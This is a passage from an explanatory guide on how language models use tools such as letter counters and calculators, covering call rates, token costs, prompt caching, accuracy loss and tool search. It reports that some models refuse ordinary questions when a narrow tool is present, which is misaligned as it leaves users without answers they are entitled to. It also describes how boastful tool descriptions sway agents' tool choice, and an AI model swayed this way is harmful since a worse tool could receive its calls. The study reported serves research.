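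These examples also show when a call is necessary, which Zeng and colleagues' preference pairs do not. On vague requests, where the useful tool is a question to the user, Mistral-Small's questions per request rose from 2.5 to 3.9, and it covered more of what users wanted. But on harder mathematics problems, its calls fell by half and its accuracy dropped from 76.0% to 69.8%. GPT-4o classified steps as needing a tool or not, and a step it can do unaided may be too hard for a smaller model.

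Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 900 examples based on its own failures, with direct answers for the tasks it could do unaided and tool calls for the rest. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the number of calls per task hardly changed (0.94 before and 0.95 after). Using 6,000 examples didn't reduce the number of calls either. The examples gave no written reasons for each choice, which may partly explain why the results differed from SMART's, though the models and tasks also differed.

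### "Always use the tool for arithmetic"

The cheapest remedy for under-calling is an instruction in the prompt. Sun and colleagues told models that "tool use is mandatory" on 450 tasks with three linked steps, a third of them arithmetic and the others fact lookups and code:

| Model | Accuracy, no instruction | Calls | Accuracy, tool mandatory | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.2% | 1,180 | 28.8% | 1,438 |
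| Qwen3-4B | 82.1% | 1,719 | 76.1% | 2,002 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% | 1,503 | 88.0% | 1,787 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.9% | 1,634 | 89.4% | 1,797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 1,005 | 42.4% | 1,288 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4% | 985 | 77.8% | 1,243 |

The instruction to call the tool at every step increased calls by 10% to 28%. It helped Llama-3.3-70B a great deal, did almost nothing for the two largest Qwen models and made Qwen3-4B worse. Models didn't always follow it, and both Llama models made fewer than the 1,350 calls that one per step would require. A setting that forces a call is more reliable, but the model can still pass the wrong numbers to the tool.

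Cheng and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of the extra calls on pure arithmetic. If Qwen3-8B had used the calculator on every problem, it would have made about 15 extra calls for each needed call it had been skipping, compared with fewer than three for Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction is therefore much more worthwhile for a model that calls the tool too rarely, provided the model can use the calculator properly.

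Extra tool calls do little harm on plain multiplication, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction to use the tool on word problems as well would make many models less accurate. Limiting the instruction to multiplication of large numbers would avoid this, as well as calls for sums like 12 + 7.

Instructions to use tools less can make a model call them too rarely. On Sun and colleagues' single-step tasks, telling Qwen3-14B to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling it that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut its calls from 2,211 to 1,020, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3% because it skipped many calls it needed along with those it didn't.

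## What does it cost to offer a tool that is rarely needed?

A developer who adds a letter counter to an assistant pays for its definition on every request, including the many that have nothing to do with letters. Each call adds more tokens and some delay. For a small tool, the tokens for both usually cost a fraction of a cent. The larger risk is that some models answer other questions worse when a tool is present, even when they don't call it.

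### Costs on every request

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend every tool definition each time. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a tool's name, description and schema count as ordinary input tokens. Anthropic's system also inserts instructions on tool use whenever a request includes at least one tool. These take 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, down from 675 on Opus 4.7. A second tool doesn't add them again, so a letter counter costs less in an assistant that already has other tools.

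The letter counter's definition in the first section probably takes 100 to 150 tokens. Most tool definitions are longer. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens per definition, and Anthropic lists 325 for its tool that runs shell commands, 974 for its text editor and about 6,600 for a set of browser tools. Even an empty list of tools can use tokens. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Chat Completions overbilling or injecting on empty tools list API parameter*, one participant left the empty list out of a request to GPT-5.6 Luna, and the input fell from 121 tokens to 25.

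Token counts grow quickly when a developer connects whole services. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes an assistant connected to GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. The definitions of their 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of these, almost as many as GitHub's 35 tools. Anthropic reports that definitions have reached 134,000 tokens in its own work, which is two-thirds of a 200,000-token context window or 13% of a million-token one. At Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million input tokens, 55,000 tokens cost 11 cents per request. Tool search avoids most of this by loading a definition only when the model looks for it.

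The total for a conversation is the number of requests multiplied by the combined length of the definitions. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* works through a company assistant with 120 tools of 395 tokens each and a conversation of 30 turns:

30 × 120 × 395 ≈ 1.42 million tokens

This would cost $2.84 on Sonnet 5.5 at the full price.

Published estimates of this overhead vary widely because they depend on the set-up. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) tested nine models and measured 2 to 30 times as many tokens as in plain chat when tools came through the Model Context Protocol. Another popular figure is that such tools use 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line programs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) warns against treating that figure as a fixed property of the protocol, since the people who measured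 it attributed it to large sets of tools and many calls. Neither figure applies to an assistant whose only tool is a letter counter.

### What prompt caching saves

Most of these tokens are the same from one request to the next. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of the beginning of a prompt and resumes from there when another request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets these prices per million input tokens:

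| Model | Ordinary input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 |

With caching, tool definitions cost 25% more than usual on the first request and a tenth of the usual price or less on later ones. On Sonnet 5.5, the definitions in the 120-tool example would cost about 26 cents (12 cents to write them to the cache once and 14 cents to read them 29 times) instead of $2.84.

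Caching saves money only if requests come often enough. By default, a cache entry expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, and each use renews it for free. If an assistant gets one request every ten minutes, its developer would pay the 25% surcharge each time and never benefit. The developer could use a one-hour cache instead, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary price. The cached text must also be at least 512 tokens long on the newest Claude models. A letter counter and Anthropic's tool instructions are too short on their own, but the developer's instructions and the conversation also count towards the minimum.

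Caching lowers the price of tool definitions, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't change the number of tokens in the context. A set of tools that fills an eighth of the window still does so when cached, and any effect the definitions have on the model's answers remains.

Caching also makes it expensive to change the tools during a conversation. The prompt starts with the tool definitions, followed by the system message and the conversation, and a change at any point invalidates the cache from there on. Suppose a conversation on Sonnet 5.5 has reached 100,000 tokens when the developer's software adds a letter counter because the user has asked about spelling. Reading the conversation from the cache would have cost 1 cent, but writing it to the cache again costs 25 cents. The 24-cent difference would pay for including a tool definition of 500 cached tokens in 4,800 requests, so in a long conversation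 it is much cheaper to include a small tool from the start.

Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that tool search adds a definition at the current point in the conversation, so the earlier text is unchanged and can still be read from the cache. A test feature from September 2026 lets developers add tools the same way themselves. Turning on the setting that requires a tool call is less disruptive than editing a definition, but it still voids the cached conversation. If a harness forces a call only on arithmetic questions, the developer could therefore pay to process the whole conversation again each time.

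### What each call adds

Every call requires another pass of the model, and Anthropic puts the delay at hundreds of milliseconds to seconds per round trip. The call is billed as output, which costs five times as much per token as input on Claude models, and the second request includes the whole conversation again. For a letter counter, resending the conversation can be the largest expense. The call takes perhaps 60 tokens, or $0.0006 on Sonnet 5.5, while resending a 50,000-token conversation costs $0.005 if it is cached and $0.10 if it isn't.

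Some tools also cost money each time they are used. Anthropic charges 1 cent per web search. Its code interpreter is free for the first 1,550 hours a month, then costs 5 cents an hour. Each use is billed for at least five minutes, so a quick sum beyond the free hours costs about 0.4 cents. A letter counter on the developer's own machine costs almost nothing to run.

The results then stay in the context window. A count or a product takes only a few tokens, but an average web page takes about 2,500 and a research paper can take 125,000. With several calls in a row, the model rereads each earlier result every time it writes a new call. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) gives a cost model for this. If each of N calls returns r tokens, the results the model has reread by the time it writes the last call come to

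r × N(N − 1) / 2

Twenty calls that return 1,000 tokens each produce 20,000 tokens of results, but the model has reread 190,000 tokens of earlier results by the last call. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the amount reread. Caching reduces the price of the reread tokens, and a harness can delete old results that are no longer useful.

### Running several calls in one script

A model can avoid most of these round trips by writing a short program that makes all the calls. Anthropic illustrates this with the question of which team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, Claude gets the list of 20 people, fetches each person's expenses, and has to add up more than 2,000 expense lines itself. Claude can instead write a script that fetches the expenses in a loop, adds them up and compares them with the budgets. The script runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it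 needs a tool result. Claude receives only the script's final output, the two or three people who overspent.

If 20 calls run inside one script, the model doesn't need the 19 or more extra passes between them. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. Anthropic sells this feature and reported the results itself, but the token saving follows directly from keeping intermediate results out of the context.

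A script would suit the earlier example of finding every word in a poem with exactly two r's, because it can check every word and return a short list. For a single question about "strawberry", a script would add a step without saving any work.

### How long tools take in practice

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, measured the delay in January 2026 on two tasks. One was a set of questions about events, with a number, a name or yes or no as the answer. The other was to write persuasive replies to people on Reddit who had invited others to change their minds. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini either answered directly or went through a cycle of planning, calling tools and revising the plan. The table shows each model's best set of tools:

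| Task | Model and tools | Direct answer | Time | With tools | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event questions | GPT-4o, structured database | 47.5% | 8 s | 67.5% | 317 s |
| Event questions | GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia search | 35% | 7 s | 55% | 84 s |
| Persuasive replies | GPT-4o, web search | 70% | 6 s | 40% | 21–27 s |
| Persuasive replies | GPT-4o mini, web search | 75% | 6 s | 50% | 150–216 s |

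Both models gained 20 points on the event questions, but GPT-4o took about 40 times as long as before. It spent an extra 309 seconds on each question and got one more in five right, or 26 minutes per additional correct answer. The figure for GPT-4o mini was about 6 minutes.

Tools made the models slower and less accurate at writing persuasive replies. That accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because a reply counted as correct if enough of its words matched a reply written by a person, so a good argument in different words would be marked wrong.

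Each percentage is based on 40 examples, so a 20-point gain means eight more correct answers. The researchers had also used half of those examples to adjust their prompts. Planning took additional time, and the databases and search engines were outside services. A calculator needs neither planning nor outside services, and normally adds one short round trip. The study is more useful as a warning about adding a research process to an assistant whose users mostly ask simple questions.

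### Correct answers lost when a tool is present

The added expense and delay described so far are easy to measure. A change in the model's other answers is harder to notice. In the last section, GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on easy school problems when it had a Python interpreter, although it called the interpreter on only about one in ten questions. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested directly whether the presence of an unnecessary tool can have this effect.

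They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. The first question in a pair needs the tool and the second doesn't, although both are on the same subject. For example:

| Tool | Question that needs it | Question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Current weather | What is the current weather in Paris? | Which atmospheric layer contains most weather? |
| Definite integrals | Evaluate the integral of x² from 0 to 2 | Find the indefinite integral of x² |
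| Place data | What is the current population of Nagpur? | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Translation | Translate "Good morning" to French | What language is spoken in France? |

Six models answered the second kind of question with and without the tool in the context. Nothing else changed, and the prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged calls. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged whether each reply, including its own, contained the correct answer. The last column of the results shows what happened when the researchers added an instruction about the tool:

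| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool present | Tool called | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
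| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

Across the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Needless calls can't explain the whole drop. Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions, so it must have lost at least 68 points without making a call. Grok called the tool twice as often and got every question right. Llama, however, called the tool on three-quarters of the questions, and many of its failures probably came from those calls.

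Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly answered that an anemometer measures wind speed. With the weather tool present, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. A usual test of whether a model avoids irrelevant tools would miss this problem, because Flash-Lite did avoid the tool, even though it left the question unanswered.

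Scores varied widely by subject. The median across models was only 37% for indefinite integrals and 38% for geography, compared with 91% for measurement. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models do worst when the question is very close to what the tool does, as with the two kinds of integral. The measurement questions don't fit this explanation well. One asks how many metres are in a kilometre, which is very close to what a unit converter does. The converter could even answer it, so some of these questions may have been within the tool's scope.

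The researchers also asked the second question after the model had used the tool correctly in the same conversation, which might have shown it that the tool was just one of its resources. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but lost another 232 that they had previously kept. Llama's score rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each fell by 2 to 3 points.

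A four-sentence instruction worked better, raising the average from 63.5% to 88.0% and recovering about 70% of the loss. It told the models that tools are optional, that having one does not limit their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question.

The instruction had mixed effects on the questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on 72.4% of them instead of 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Flash-Lite's rose from 78.8% to 95.8% and Llama's from 35.0% to 87.2%. Average accuracy over the six models rose both on these questions and on those that didn't need the tool. Because the effect varied by model, a developer would have to test the instruction on the model in use.

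The size of the effect in a real assistant is uncertain. Every question was about the tool's subject, whereas most requests to a general assistant have nothing to do with spelling or arithmetic. The assistant had only one narrow tool, which may have made it seem like a specialised service. Each model answered each question once per condition, and the judge graded its own replies and those of two other Gemini models. None of the ten tools was a letter counter or a basic calculator, and the study didn't include the leading models of late 2026. However, the drops of 34 to 76 points in four of the six models are far too large to be chance.

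### The cost of the calling format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, looked for losses in the calling process itself. They gave three models school math problems, most of them with added sentences that were irrelevant or confusing, and introduced a calculator in stages:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
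| Prompt in tool-calling format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls allowed, but with dummy results | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss before the last row a "tool-use tax". By their account, calling the calculator lowered scores by 40 to 55 points, and its results then raised them by 21 to 28. This split probably exaggerates both figures, because a dummy result harms a model that depends on the calculator more than having to follow a format does, and a working calculator then undoes that harm. Comparing the first and last rows avoids this problem and gives a loss of 14 to 33 points. The confusing sentences aren't the main cause of this loss, because the gap was slightly larger on the base version of the problems. Wu and colleagues' calculator also made most models worse at word problems.

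A tool can also divert a self-improving automated system from more useful changes. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang et al., August 2026) is a coding study in which models revised their own harness over several rounds after examining their failures. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a tool for finding duplicated code, on tasks where this seemed useful. Its success rate fell from 11.1% to 9.3% with the tool, but rose to 22.2% from the same starting point without it. According to the records, the system spent its rounds working the tool into the harness instead of writing the simple rules that helped elsewhere, such as not editing the test files. This was one run with one model and one programming language, so the 13-point difference may be partly noise.

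### Net benefit per request

All of these costs fit into one formula. The average net benefit of offering a tool, per request, is

p × c × g × V − [d × t + r × k + (1 − p) × h × V]

where

- p is the share of requests that need the tool,
- c is the chance that the model calls it on those requests,
- g is how much a call then raises the chance of a correct answer,
- V is the value of a correct answer, in dollars,
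- d is the number of tokens in the definition and any added instructions,
- t is the price per token,
- r is the average number of calls per request, needed or not,
- k is the cost of a call, including the value of the user's time, and
- h is the loss of accuracy on requests that don't need the tool.

The first part is the benefit. The part in brackets is the cost of the definition and the calls, plus the value of the correct answers lost elsewhere. If the gain g is negative, as it was for Llama3.2-3B with a calculator, the tool isn't worthwhile at any price.

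Suppose an assistant on Sonnet 5.5 receives 1,000 requests, and 1% of them need a letter counter. The model always calls the tool when it is needed, and each call raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. The tool's definition and Anthropic's instructions take 500 tokens. The prices and Anthropic's share of the tokens are real figures, and the rest are assumptions.

Ten requests need the tool, and it makes three more of them correct. The 1,000 requests carry 500,000 extra tokens, which cost $1.00 at the full price or $0.05 once they are in the cache. That is $0.10 or $0.005 for each useful call. (On Sonnet 4.5, at $3 per million tokens and with cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it would have been $0.15 or $0.015.) The choice of model matters as much as caching:

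| Model | Per useful call, full price | Per useful call, cached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.005 | $0.0005 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.005 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.40 | $0.01 |

The tool produces three extra correct answers for every ten useful calls, so on Sonnet 5.5 each extra correct answer costs about 33 cents in tokens for the tool's definition without caching, or just under 2 cents with it. The calls themselves add little in a short conversation. At a tenth of a cent each, 30 calls, including 20 needless ones, would cost 3 cents.

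Writing out the letters is even cheaper. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, spelling a short word with a running total takes perhaps 40 tokens, or $0.0004, and only ten of the 1,000 requests need it. The total is less than half a cent, compared with 5 cents for the cached definition. For a model that spells reliably, the tool is worth offering only if it improves accuracy.

Lost accuracy can easily outweigh all of these sums. The other 990 requests don't need the tool, and if the model gets 0.3% fewer of them right, it loses three correct answers. This cancels the three it gained, whatever a correct answer is worth and however cheap the tokens are. In general, the two sides balance when

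h = p × c × g / (1 − p)

which is 0.01 × 1 × 0.3 / 0.99, or about 0.3 points. If the model calls the tool on only a quarter of the requests that need it, the limit falls to less than 0.1 points.

Paturi and colleagues measured an average loss of 35 points, more than 100 times this limit, but this loss applies only to questions on the same subject as the tool. Nine such questions among the 990 would cancel the benefit. With the added instruction, the average loss is 10 points, and about 29 such questions would be needed. A model like Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost nothing when the tool was present, would keep the benefit.

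The calculation changes when users need the tool often. If 20% of requests to a homework assistant call for exact arithmetic and the other assumptions stay the same, a calculator makes 60 more answers correct per 1,000 requests. The definition then costs half a cent per useful call, even without caching. The model could lose up to 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on the other requests before the calculator reduced the total number of correct answers.

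## How does a model choose among many tools?

A language model chooses a tool by comparing the request with each tool's name, description and parameters, because it has no other information about what the tool does. It makes more mistakes as the number of tools grows, especially when their descriptions are similar. Tool search shortens the list of tools by keeping most definitions out of the context window until the model looks for them. This works poorly for a letter counter, because a model that doesn't realise it miscounts letters has no reason to look for one.

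### Names and descriptions

Suppose a user asks for the total of 48.20, 17.95 and 102.40, and the assistant has three tools. Their developer could describe them vaguely or specifically:

| Tool | Vague description | Specific description |
|---|---|---|
| calculator | Evaluates expressions | Works out an arithmetic expression exactly. Use for any sum, product or percentage |
| run_python | Runs code | Runs a Python program. Use for tasks with loops, data files or text processing |
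| spreadsheet | Helps with numbers, sums and totals | Reads and edits cells in an existing spreadsheet file |

With the vague descriptions, the spreadsheet tool looks like the best match for "total", although it can't do anything useful without a file. A model that calls it may get an error or create a spreadsheet the user didn't ask for. The other two tools would both return 168.55. With the specific descriptions, the calculator is the obvious choice, even though the code for all three tools is unchanged.

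OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for tool definitions, which means checking whether a person could use the tool correctly with only the information the model gets. Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how the wording of a tool's description alone affects which tool a model uses. They gave models two copies of the tool that a request needed and edited the description of one copy. In one test, the added text called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and said to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly on 78.3% of requests and the original on 10.5%. Describing the tool as "actively maintained" also led GPT-4.1 to favor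 the edited copy (79.7% against 18.6%) but had less effect on Qwen2.5-7B (47.7% against 27.1%).

A tool's position in the list also affected how often the model used it. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every wording test in both orders.

These edits hardly changed how many requests the models got right, because both copies did the same job. If the edited tool had been worse, the same sentence could have led the models to send it most of their calls. Every request needed the tool, so the experiment can't show whether a boastful description also causes needless calls.

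Models also have habits in choosing tools that don't come from the descriptions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared 27 models in pairs, looking at the mix of tools each used on tasks that both had solved. Of the 24 models tested alongside another from the same company, 14 (58%) had a mix most similar to that of a model from their own company, compared with about 11% expected by chance. A developer who has adjusted descriptions to suit one company's model should therefore test them again before switching to another company's.

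### Accuracy as the list grows

According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. OpenAI recommends making fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn, but calls this "just a soft suggestion". Neither company publishes the measurements behind its number.

Independent tests show that longer tool lists reduce accuracy by widely varying amounts. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 98.4%, lost 9 to 10 percentage points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) placed the right tool among randomly chosen others until the definitions filled up to 120,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by between 7% and 85%, depending on the model, compared with a list of 8,000 tokens.

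Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on "skills", which are named sets of instructions that a model picks from a list much as it picks a tool. Both models chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200.

### More text or more similar options?

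A longer list of tools gives the model more text to read and more chances to confuse one tool with another. Li tested the two effects separately.

Li tested whether the length of instructions affects accuracy by giving each skill about 30, 100 or 300 tokens of instructions. With 100 skills, the total ranges from about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. Accuracy was much the same at all three lengths.

To test how similarity between skills affects accuracy, Li kept the number of skills at 20. When all 20 were distinct, the models chose correctly every time. When the list held ten skills and a similar skill for each, such as "calculate_sum" and "compute_average", accuracy was 18% to 30% lower. With two similar skills for each of the ten, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

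Similarity may also explain much of the collapse at 200 skills. Li's full set of 200 had five versions of each of 40 kinds of skill, so the list included every near-duplicate. A model that always found the right kind and then guessed among its five versions would score 20%, which is about what the models scored. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes the result weak evidence about how models choose among 200 clearly different tools.

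Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* A separate program ranked the tools for each request and showed Claude only the top few. Claude chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but not ranked first (76.8% against 60.9%). Five tool definitions take only about 1,000 tokens, so the amount of text can hardly explain the difference.

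The amount of text may still matter in very long lists. Kate and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does, because the number of tokens grew with the number of tools. Their random tools probably included similar ones too, because the public collection they came from, which Repantis and colleagues also used, contains both "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area".

Strong models seem to cope well with a few extra tools. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the tools for a math problem plus five others from the same branch of mathematics. Claude 4.6's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-5's stayed at 99.2%. But GPT-5 called a tool on only about one problem in twenty, so a wrong choice could rarely affect its answers. Claude used tools on about two-thirds of the problems, so its result is better evidence.

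*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently help models solve problems. One possible explanation it gives is that two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions can crowd out the right one. A calculator and a code interpreter overlap in a similar way for everyday arithmetic, so a developer who offers both needs to describe clearly when to use each.

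### Tool search step by step

Anthropic's version of tool search works like this:

1. The developer sends every definition with the request, as usual, but marks most of them as deferred. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.
2. Anthropic's system leaves the deferred definitions out of the context window. Claude starts with the search tool and any tools the developer chose to keep loaded.
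3. When Claude needs something else, it writes a search, either as a text pattern or in ordinary words, depending on the version of the search tool.
4. The system compares the search with the names and descriptions of the tools and their parameters. It returns up to five matches by default, though Claude can ask for more.
5. The system adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation.
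6. Claude chooses one and calls it in the normal way. It can use the tool again later without another search.

If nothing matches, Claude gets an empty list and no error message.

Anthropic reports that tool search typically cuts the tokens used for tool definitions by more than 85%. In an example with more than 50 tools, the total context used before work began fell from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. However, each search adds a round trip.

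The same November 2025 article by Anthropic reports that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The figures come from the company's own tests of a feature it sells, and the article doesn't give the number of tools or tasks.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it tested tool search on 250 tasks with tools from 36 services. Tool search cut total tokens by 47% but left accuracy unchanged. Newer models may lose less accuracy when given a long list of tools, so tool search would improve their accuracy less. That would also fit the smaller gain for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4, but it is only a guess because the two companies used different tasks.

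### When the search misses the right tool

Tests by other companies are less favourable. Arcade.dev, which sells tools for AI assistants, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 simple requests, such as sending an email to a colleague. Anthropic's search returned the right tool for 14 requests when searching by text patterns and 16 when searching by ordinary words. At least one miss seems harshly scored, because the search returned "Youtube_SearchForVideos" when the test expected "Youtube_SearchVideos".

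Stacklok, which sells a competing search product, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool 34% of the time with Anthropic's search and 94% of the time with Stacklok's. Most of the difference came from the search step, because Anthropic's search found the right tool only 48% of the time. Stacklok and Arcade.dev both benefit from a poor result for Anthropic, and Arcade.dev's sample is tiny, but they agree that a search over thousands of tools often misses the right one.

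Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a similar problem with the company's own search. In a test on a public collection of more than 44,000 tools, the first ten results included only 40% to 46% of the right ones. Many descriptions used technical terms that users wouldn't. After Microsoft added likely search words, the model was still slightly less accurate than with every tool loaded, but the difference was within about 4%. Search saved more than 60% of the tokens with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000.

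Searching by meaning as well as by keyword can help find a tool when the request and the tool's description use different words. In *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), a keyword search for "Slack" found nothing because no description included the word. A combined search put a suitable tool among the first five results for 43 of 45 requests. A keyword search for "character frequency" would also miss the letter counter from the first section, because its description is "Counts how often a letter occurs in a text".

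### Why deferring can hide a letter counter

Tool search depends on the model noticing that it needs a tool. A model has a clear reason to search when asked about today's weather, which it can't know, but when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", it can write a number without searching. Cheng and colleagues found that models often skip a calculator they need even when its definition is in the prompt. A deferred tool is even easier to overlook.

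A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4o ran code on about 90% of letter questions in Chen and colleagues' tests, when it could see the interpreter. Suppose a model would use a visible letter counter equally often, but would search for a hidden one on only 30% of letter questions. If the search finds the counter 64% of the time, as in Arcade.dev's better result, the model gets the tool on

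0.30 × 0.64 ≈ 19%

of the questions. The 30% is an assumption, and none of the tests above included a deferred letter counter. But even a perfect search would bring the figure only to 30%.

Microsoft advises developers to tell the model to search before it concludes that a capability is missing. This wouldn't help if the model answers letter-counting questions directly, because it would never reach that conclusion. The instruction would have to mention letter questions specifically, which might make it nearly as long as the tool's definition.

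How much a model can see of a deferred tool depends on the provider. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that when a developer defers a single function, the model still sees its name and description but not its parameters. The model could therefore still call a letter counter deferred this way. If the developer puts the counter in a group, the model initially sees only the group's name and description, and a name like "text utilities" might give little hint that the group contains a letter counter. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents gives the model a summary of the available tools, and developers can add a list of categories to the instructions.

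The usual advice is to keep frequently used tools loaded and defer the rest. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used, and Microsoft's system can select them automatically from past use. Under this rule, an assistant would defer a letter counter because people rarely ask about letters. Whether the model would notice that a tool is missing matters more. A flight-status tool can be safe to defer because the model can't look up a flight by itself, so it would notice that it needs the tool.

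Deferring a letter counter also saves very few tokens. Anthropic's search tool takes about 500 tokens, several times as many as the counter's definition, so adding search to an assistant with few other tools just to defer the counter would use more tokens than it saved. If the assistant already uses search for hundreds of tools, the developer can keep the counter loaded as an exception. GitHub's command-line assistant, for example, has a setting that keeps all the tools from a chosen server loaded.

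### Loading, routing or one code interpreter

Keeping the letter counter loaded is the simplest arrangement, but the model still has to choose to use it. Its definition also stays in the context during unrelated questions, and in Paturi and colleagues' tests, narrow tools made some models less accurate on such questions.

The alternative is routing, in which a separate program reads each request first and decides which tools the model should see or use. The router can be a keyword rule, a small classifier or a ranking program like the one Repantis and colleagues tested. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use start from a given list of tools, so they don't measure how that list is chosen. For spelling, the advantage of a router is that it can recognise a question about letters even if the model would confidently give a wrong answer.

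The router can also make mistakes. A rule that looks for "how many" and "letters" would wrongly flag "How many letters did Darwin write?" and miss "Is there a second m in 'accommodate'?" When few requests need the tool, false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are about spelling, and the router catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags about 19 requests, of which about 10 are false alarms. If the router forces a tool call each time, the model has to invent a word and a letter for questions that have neither. Making the tool available without requiring its use does less harm.

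A router can be inconvenient in long conversations because changing the tool definitions invalidates the cached text. OpenAI has a setting that avoids this by limiting which tools the model may call while leaving the full list in place. Routing this way reduces wrong choices but not the number of tokens, since the prompt still contains every definition.

An assistant with a code interpreter may not need a router or a letter counter, and leaving out the small tools gives the model fewer similar options to confuse. The interpreter is also worth keeping loaded for its many other uses. However, the model may answer some letter questions without it, because a name like "run_python" doesn't suggest spelling. A developer can add a sentence to the interpreter's description, such as "Use this to count letters and for exact arithmetic", which adds about a dozen tokens.

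## What should a spelling tool or calculator accept and return?

A spelling tool or calculator should accept as few inputs as the task allows, with a clear rule for each, and should do conversions and checks in its own code. A letter counter needs a text, a letter and perhaps a setting for capitals and accents. A calculator needs an expression and the number of decimal places. Developers can force a call to fit these rules, but it can still contain the wrong word or expression, because the model has to work out what to ask for and copy the input exactly.

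### What a schema specifies

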